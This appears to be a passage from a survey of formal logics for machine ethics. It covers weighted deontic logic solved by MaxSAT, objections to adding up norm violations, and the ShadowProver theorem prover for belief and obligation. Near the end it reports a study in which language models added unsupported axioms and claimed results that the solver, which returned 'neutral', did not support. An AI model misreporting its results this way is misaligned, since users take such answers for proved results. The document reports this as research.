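The objective and subjective verdicts are certain to agree if the problem is local and truthful. It is local if three conditions hold:

- The agent has a definite belief about whether each norm exists, or decides this itself.
- It has a definite belief about whether the content of each norm is true, or decides this itself.
- The condition of each norm refers only to the agent's own beliefs.

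The problem is truthful if everything the agent believes about the fixed facts is correct. But the result only requires the agent's beliefs about the norms and their contents to be true. For example, if a norm applies whenever the car believes that an ambulance is coming, it applies even when that belief is false, so both verdicts still agree.

Engesser and Ciabattoni make the car example local by rewriting its norms. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and does not consider a cyclist possible, and must not move right if it considers a cyclist possible. Each norm has weight 1. Suppose again that there is no cyclist but the car is unsure. Moving right then violates a norm of weight 1 and staying violates none, both objectively and subjectively.

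The verdicts agree because the norms now refer only to the car's uncertainty about a cyclist, not to the cyclist. The car has no more information than before, and the ambulance still has to wait. Rewriting norms this way makes sense for deciding whether the car is to blame, but it is less useful for deciding whether the car needs a better camera, because the objective cost no longer shows that anything went wrong.

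For local problems, a program can find the subjectively best decision with a solver for weighted partial MaxSAT. Such a solver looks for a way of making letters true or false that satisfies all the "hard" formulas and loses as little weight as possible on the "soft" ones. The translation works as follows:

1. Each act the agent can choose becomes a letter.
2. The constraint on possible decisions becomes a hard formula.
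3. For each norm n, a new letter zₙ stands for "n is violated". A hard formula makes zₙ true exactly when the choice violates n, given what the agent believes.
4. For each norm, "not zₙ" becomes a soft formula with the norm's weight.

In the rewritten example, the first norm cannot be violated, because the car considers a cyclist possible. The second is violated exactly when r is true, so the solver makes r false without penalty. If the problem is also truthful, the result is objectively best as well. The translation takes polynomial time, but the resulting MaxSAT problem can still be hard. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, and it doesn't cover the original car example, which is not local.

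### Broken duties and exceptions

Weights handle broken duties quite well. Suppose you ought to return a library book on time (weight 3), and if you do not, you ought to pay a fine (weight 1). The penalty is 0 for returning it on time, 3 for returning it late and paying the fine, and 4 for returning it late without paying. Any positive weights would rank these outcomes in the same order. Unlike in Hatschka and colleagues' program, the original duty remains in force after you break it. It counts as broken, and the grammar prevents it from combining with the duty to pay. Chisholm's man gets equally sensible advice. He should go to help his neighbours and tell them he is coming, or say nothing if he is certain to stay at home.

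Exceptions are more difficult. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving a more specific norm a higher weight than the general one. Suppose that crossing a red light is forbidden (weight 5), but that a driver must cross if a police officer waves the car through (weight 6). Crossing violates the norm of weight 5 and stopping violates the norm of weight 6, so the car correctly crosses. But crossing still counts as a violation, although the driver has done nothing wrong. If the car could avoid the junction by breaking a parking rule of weight 1, it would do that instead.

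A duty stays in force when it is breached but is cancelled by an exception, yet the weights penalize both. The fence scenario, one of the puzzles that Hatschka and colleagues use as tests, involves both a breach and an exception. In one common version, there must be no fence around a cottage, any fence there is must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. In this logic "permitted" means "not forbidden", so this last rule, a permission, contradicts the general ban when the cottage is by the sea. The programmer can write the exception into the ban instead ("no fence unless the cottage is by the sea"), but must then know all the exceptions before writing the rule.

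In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan handle such permissions separately. Their agents learn by trial and error and receive penalties for violating norms. A permission specifies when the agent is exempt from an obligation.

### Can violations be added up?

Engesser and Ciabattoni describe adding up violations as a sort of utilitarian perspective. It conflicts with many ethical theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, for the most familiar kind of deontologist, each agent should obey moral norms, not maximise how often they are kept. If killing has weight 100 and missing an appointment has weight 1, a machine that adds up violations would kill someone to avoid missing 101 appointments.

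A designer can prevent this by giving the prohibition on killing a greater weight than all the lesser norms together. The sum then works like a strict ranking. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts* includes an algorithm for finding penalties that enforce a given ranking, which earlier work had found by trial and error. But Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, warn that a strict ranking can make an agent ignore everything except its highest norm. If every useful act slightly increases the risk of violating that norm, the agent will avoid them all. Their method therefore lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one.

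W. D. Ross objected to fixed rankings for a different reason. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but keeping a very important promise can matter more than preventing a mild harm. The objection also applies to giving each norm a fixed weight.

Ranking norms also does not help when both options involve the same norm. Deontologists generally hold that one may not kill an innocent person even to prevent five other killings. In the decision problem, facts outside the agent's control stay the same whatever it does, so normally it cannot prevent other people's violations by committing its own. But if the programmer makes the five killings depend on the agent's choice and counts them as violations, the program will recommend killing the one person.

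Some philosophers reply that wrongs done to different people cannot be added, because nobody suffers the total. According to the encyclopedia, the same reasoning seems to apply to harms. If it does, there would be no reason to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, a conclusion few deontologists accept.

One could instead make a prohibition absolute by putting it into the constraint on possible decisions. This works unless two absolute prohibitions together rule out every option. The framework requires at least one possible decision, so it would then give no answer. The philosopher Lisa Tessman thinks that moral requirements do sometimes conflict even when nothing can compensate for violating them.

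Weights also make every pair of norms comparable. Suppose Sartre's student gives equal weight to fighting and to staying with his mother, and has also promised to feed a neighbour's cat, which he can do only if he stays. That promise then decides in favour of staying, however little weight it has. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) allows two rules for a self-driving car to be incomparable, so that neither is more important and they are not equally important. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) gives each rule both a weight and a priority. An agent can trade off violations of rules with the same priority, but it cannot justify breaking a higher-priority rule by satisfying any number of lower-priority ones.

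Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic could work with any of these methods, because it determines which norms an act violates before anyone adds up the weights. Their MaxSAT translation could even handle strict priorities, given large enough weights. It could not handle incomparable norms, because the solver minimises a single total. The logic should therefore identify violations in a separate step from comparing them, and take the rule for comparison from the ethical theory.

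### Requirements met and missed

The logic partly meets R1. It combines beliefs with obligations and allows beliefs about other agents' beliefs, but it has no operator for intention, so it cannot state the doctrine of double effect. Under this logic, a driver who swerves to hit a cyclist and one who swerves to avoid a child violate the same norm with the same penalty. The logic does not meet R3, because it refers to agents only by name.

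A propositional logic has no quantifiers, so the programmer needs a separate norm for each person or object. This also affects how violations are counted. If "do not steal" is a single atom, stealing ten things counts as one violation, just as stealing one thing does. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* uses rules with variables, such as "do not leave the store while holding anything you have not bought", and counts each stolen item as a separate violation.

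Neither the beliefs nor the duties have times, so R2 is missing too. The agents in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts* can have duties with deadlines, but they have no beliefs for the duties to depend on.

Finally, the logic cannot express an obligation to believe something. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who ought to know that an illness has no cure. Without such duties, an agent can avoid norms that depend on its beliefs by staying ignorant. A provider that never tests its system, for example, never believes that the system is faulty. The designer could add a duty to run the test, since running a test is an act. But the decision problem fixes the agent's beliefs about the facts before the agent chooses, so nothing it learned from the test could affect what it ought to do next.

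## A theorem prover for belief and obligation

Engesser and Ciabattoni restricted their logic enough that a propositional solver could do the reasoning. The Rensselaer group kept quantifiers and nested attitudes in DCEC, which therefore needed its own prover. ShadowProver, the program that checked the trolley cases, was designed to use an existing first-order prover for most of the reasoning.

Govindarajulu and colleagues reject two simple ways of doing this. The first turns the modal operators into predicates, which is the fastest method but leads to the contradiction about the owner of the knife. The second writes DCEC's entire proof system in first-order logic. Formulas become objects, "and" becomes a function that builds one formula out of two, and each inference rule becomes an axiom, such as "if x and y are provable, so is and(x, y)". This can be slow, because the prover must handle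 "and" and "not" through axioms instead of its built-in methods.

*Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems* (2022) tests a third method, the kind of embedding that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used for Gewirth's argument. It compares the results of provers run on the translated problems with those of provers built for modal logic, and treats any disagreement as a sign of a possible error. DCEC has no possible-worlds semantics to embed. Govindarajulu and colleagues also knew of no similar prover to compare theirs with, so they planned to isolate fragments of DCEC that other systems could handle.

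### How shadowing works

They present their method for a small calculus, the fragment of DCEC with belief, obligation and goals that Chisholm's man tested earlier. It has three rules:

- Resolution: from "A or B" and "not A or C", infer "B or C". If the formulas contain variables, the rule first looks for values that make the two A's match.
- Resolution inside beliefs: if an agent believes "A or B" at one time and "not A or C" at another, it believes "B or C" from the later of those times onwards.
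- Goals: if an agent believes φ, and believes that it is obligated to ψ if φ, then ψ is one of its goals.

The prover works in a loop:

1. Replace every modal formula with a new letter, called its shadow. The same formula always gets the same letter.
2. Give the result to a first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
3. Otherwise, apply the modal rules to the original formulas and add the conclusions. This includes running the whole procedure on the contents of each agent's beliefs.
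4. If step 3 added nothing, report failure. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* page describes the same loop and names SNARK as the first-order prover. Shadowing prevents the contradiction about the knife by turning "a knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" into a single letter. The letter does not contain the phrase "the owner of the knife", so SNARK cannot replace that phrase with "Moe".

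In the paper's example, John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the program has to prove that he believes he is both happy and smiling. The shadows of the two premises are p and q, and the shadow of the goal is r.

| Round | Premises SNARK receives | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, q | r | No proof |
| 2 | p, q, r | r | Proof |

Between the rounds, the program derives "happy and smiling" from the contents of John's beliefs and adds it as a further belief. The full DCEC has a rule for this step, but the three rules of the small calculus are not enough for it. Resolution needs a sentence in one premise and its negation in the other, and "happy" and "smiling" contain no such pair.

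### Quantifiers and beliefs

The small calculus meets R1, R2 and R4, according to its designers. It does not meet R3 because it has no symbol for "she herself". However, it does not fully meet R2, because the printed rule for goals leaves out the times. Beliefs never lapse, so a robot that has delivered a medicine would still have the delivery as a goal unless the obligation itself specified a time.

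R4 causes more trouble, because shadowing can go wrong when a quantifier reaches into a belief. Consider these premises about a rescue robot:

1. For every x, if x is a child, the robot believes that x is in danger.
2. For every x, if the robot believes that x is in danger, it carries x outside.
3. Tim is a child.

The robot therefore carries Tim outside. But "the robot believes that x is in danger" appears in both of the first two premises, so the same letter, s, replaces it in both, and s contains no x. SNARK can derive s from the fact that Tim is a child, and from s that the robot carries everybody outside, including the firefighters. If the second premise used y instead of x, the letters would differ and SNARK would not derive the conclusion about Tim.

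Writing the shadow as s(x) would fix this example, but SNARK could then swap names inside the shadow, and the contradiction about the knife would return. The published sketch has no step for such cases, though the program may have a safeguard. One solution is to let quantifiers outside a belief bind variables inside it only when every object has a single name.

### Finding out that a belief was wrong

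Suppose a signalling robot believes at time 1 that the track is clear, and learns at time 2 that it is not. If somebody has just stepped onto the track, the event calculus avoids a conflict by putting times on the facts, so "the track is clear at time 1" and "the track is not clear at time 2" can both be true.

But if somebody was on the track all along, the robot learns at time 2 that the track was not clear at time 1. The belief rule combines this with the earlier belief, and the robot then believes a contradiction. The three rules alone would derive nothing further, since resolution cannot introduce new content. But the algorithm runs a first-order prover on the robot's beliefs, and anything follows from a contradiction. The robot therefore believes it is obligated to throw the switch and also obligated not to, and both become goals. In the full DCEC, an intention also requires a real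 obligation, but the robot would believe that the condition of every such obligation held.

The program's own premises remain consistent, because "the robot believes a contradiction" is not itself a contradiction. An outside checker could still use the prover, but a robot that acted on these beliefs would be useless after its first mistake.

The inductive version of DCEC partly fixes this. Giancola (2023) developed it in *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* for cases such as a driver who has a green light but sees another car accelerating towards a red one. Beliefs have levels of likelihood, and an agent draws conclusions only from beliefs that are consistent with one another, which prevents the explosion. A belief persists unless the program can prove that the agent no longer holds it. The old belief about the track would therefore be removed only if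 believing that the track was not clear implied not believing that it was clear. The rules that Bringsjord and colleagues publish do not include this implication, but they are only a selection.

Both conditions depend on the absence of a proof, which no program can always establish. If the prover runs out of time and treats the timeout as showing that no proof exists, the robot may keep a belief it should have dropped.

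Agents in this version also still believe everything that follows from any consistent set of their beliefs. An agent with a single consistent belief therefore believes every theorem, although Bringsjord and colleagues themselves point out that people cannot believe the infinitely many theorems they have never encountered.

### Soundness and completeness

ShadowProver would be sound if it proved only what DCEC's rules allow, and complete if it could find every proof they allow. Govindarajulu and colleagues left both questions open in 2019. The firefighter example shows that the published sketch is not sound as written.

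The group has proved a narrower result, for a logic that has belief but no times, quantifiers or obligations (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord 2019, *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*). Each agent has a set of sentences, and "a believes p" is true if p is provable from a's set. They show that resolution, inside or outside beliefs, never leads from truths to a falsehood. Their definition of truth still needs some work, because it can make a sentence both true and false. If an agent's set contains only "the track is clear or the signal is red", that sentence is true because it is provable, but false by the clause for "or" because neither half is provable.

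For obligation, they suggest a definition that they call only "sort of" a solution. An agent a is obligated to ψ under condition φ whenever this conditional is true: if a believes φ, then a knows that it intends ψ. A burglar who knows that he intends to break in would therefore be obligated to do so. The definition would also make weakness of will impossible, since anyone who believed that a duty's condition held would intend to fulfil the duty.

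In 2024 Bringsjord and colleagues still described soundness and completeness as beyond the scope of their paper.

### The three requirements for the reasoner

ShadowProver meets the requirement for built-in arithmetic but not the one for built-in causation. SNARK comes with a theory of simple arithmetic and lets programmers attach ordinary procedures to symbols, so it can calculate a sum instead of proving it from axioms. Causation has to come from event-calculus axioms or, as in the trolley cases, from a separate simulation.

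The requirement for explanations is easier to meet, because a program or a person can check a proof step by step. But the proof has to include the modal steps. In the example about John, SNARK's final proof is only "r, therefore r", which leaves out how John came to believe that he is both happy and smiling. The sketch returns only SNARK's proof, so the program must also record what it added between rounds. ShadowProver is connected to HyperSlate, a proof assistant where people can inspect the reasoning.

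The third requirement is to find the most ethical action, but a prover only searches for a proof of a given formula. The RAIR Lab's *Spectra*, a planner built on ShadowProver, searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. It can describe situations and actions with any DCEC formulas. Each action is defined by its preconditions, the formulas it adds and the formulas it deletes. Spectra uses the prover to determine which actions are possible and whether the goal has been reached.

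In one demonstration, three agents are in the same room. Agent a wants b, but not c, to learn its secret, and also wants to believe that b has learned it. Spectra finds a plan in which c goes into another room and a then tells b. The demonstration makes good use of nested attitudes, but it leaves out times and obligations, and the user has to supply the goal. Each action has a fixed cost, and Spectra looks for the plan with the lowest total. A lie would therefore have the same cost whether it saved a life or ruined one. Spectra does not yet find the most ethical action, although it could search the options if somebody added a way to compare their outcomes.

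### Searches that take too long

A search for a first-order proof eventually succeeds if a proof exists, but it may run forever if none does. ShadowProver's own loop may also run forever, because it reports failure only when the rules add nothing new. In DCEC every belief carries over to every later moment, so if there is no last moment, the rules can always add something once an agent believes anything. The program could avoid this by considering only the moments that the problem mentions.

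Bringsjord and colleagues also use second- and third-order logic, which quantify over properties and over properties of properties. In second-order logic, a search isn't even guaranteed to find every provable conclusion, so they set a time limit and aim to solve particular cases. None of the searches in their three 2024 case studies took more than three seconds on a laptop. They add that, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, some proofs can be enormously shorter in a higher-order logic, though the program still has to find them.

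A problem that a program can always decide may still take too long to solve. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Rating 30 ingredients one at a time takes 30 steps, but some ingredients taste good alone and terrible together. Rating every possible salad means rating 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years at one per second. A doctor choosing from 30 drugs that may interact faces the same kind of choice.

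Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. Stenseke finds that most problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This conclusion applies to machines that must find the best answer in every case, however large. A robot with four possible acts has only 15 combinations to consider, and one with 30 possible acts can settle for a good enough answer.

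### Translating ordinary language into axioms

A prover's conclusions are only as reliable as its axioms, and even experts get these wrong. For example, F1 has a misplaced negation in the double-effect paper, and Singh's definition of a well-formed maxim makes every such maxim prohibited. Researchers have recently tried having language models write the formulas.

*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) finds that dialogue models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, translate English sentences into first-order logic well. Earlier studies had disagreed about how well language models do this. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) extends the approach to obligations, permissions and prohibitions. It divides a legal text into short provisions and has language models translate each one into rules that can have exceptions.

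*Know Your Limits* (2026) reports more serious problems in legal reasoning, where models wrote constraints for a solver to check. The models added axioms that the text did not support, such as assumptions about harm. Some also reported that a claim followed from the text, or contradicted it, when running the solver gave the result "neutral". A user would mistake such an answer for a proved result. The study also found cases where the solver was right and a model reasoning without it was wrong, at rates from 0.7% for GPT to 4.4% for Claude, so the solver is still worth using if somebody makes sure that it actually runs.

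*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies the method to moral dilemmas. The language model Gemma-4 31B extracts dilemmas from a text and encodes the two competing duties for the solver Z3. Its instructions are to make the duties exclude each other when possible, for example by asserting X for one and not-X for the other. A conflict found by Z3 may therefore show only that Gemma followed its instructions. The encoding also represents a duty to do X as the fact that X happens, so Chisholm's man could not break his duty by staying at home without contradicting the axioms.

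Contradictory axioms are easy to detect automatically. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) replaces the conclusion with "False" and runs the prover again. If the prover finds a proof, the axioms contradict one another, and a language model tries to correct them. This test would not have caught the goodness premise in the Gewirth formalisation, which was consistent but implied that Ann ought to lack freedom.

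It also matters how many wrong translations pass such checks. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) measures this for mathematics, using 1,810 pairs of ordinary and formal statements. The paper calculates the share of accepted statements that are wrong and reports the lowest share for its own method. The same measure would suit ethics, because a machine will act on the axioms that pass the check.

Modal operators add another risk. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) finds that a language model may reason consistently in a default modal logic while ignoring the definitions it is given. More computation can help, but the intermediate steps may still be invalid. This could matter a good deal for DCEC because its rules for belief and obligation are unusual. The tests used only one kind of operator at a time and excluded problems with several agents, so they do not show how well models would handle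 a rescuer's belief that a bystander believes she ought to help.
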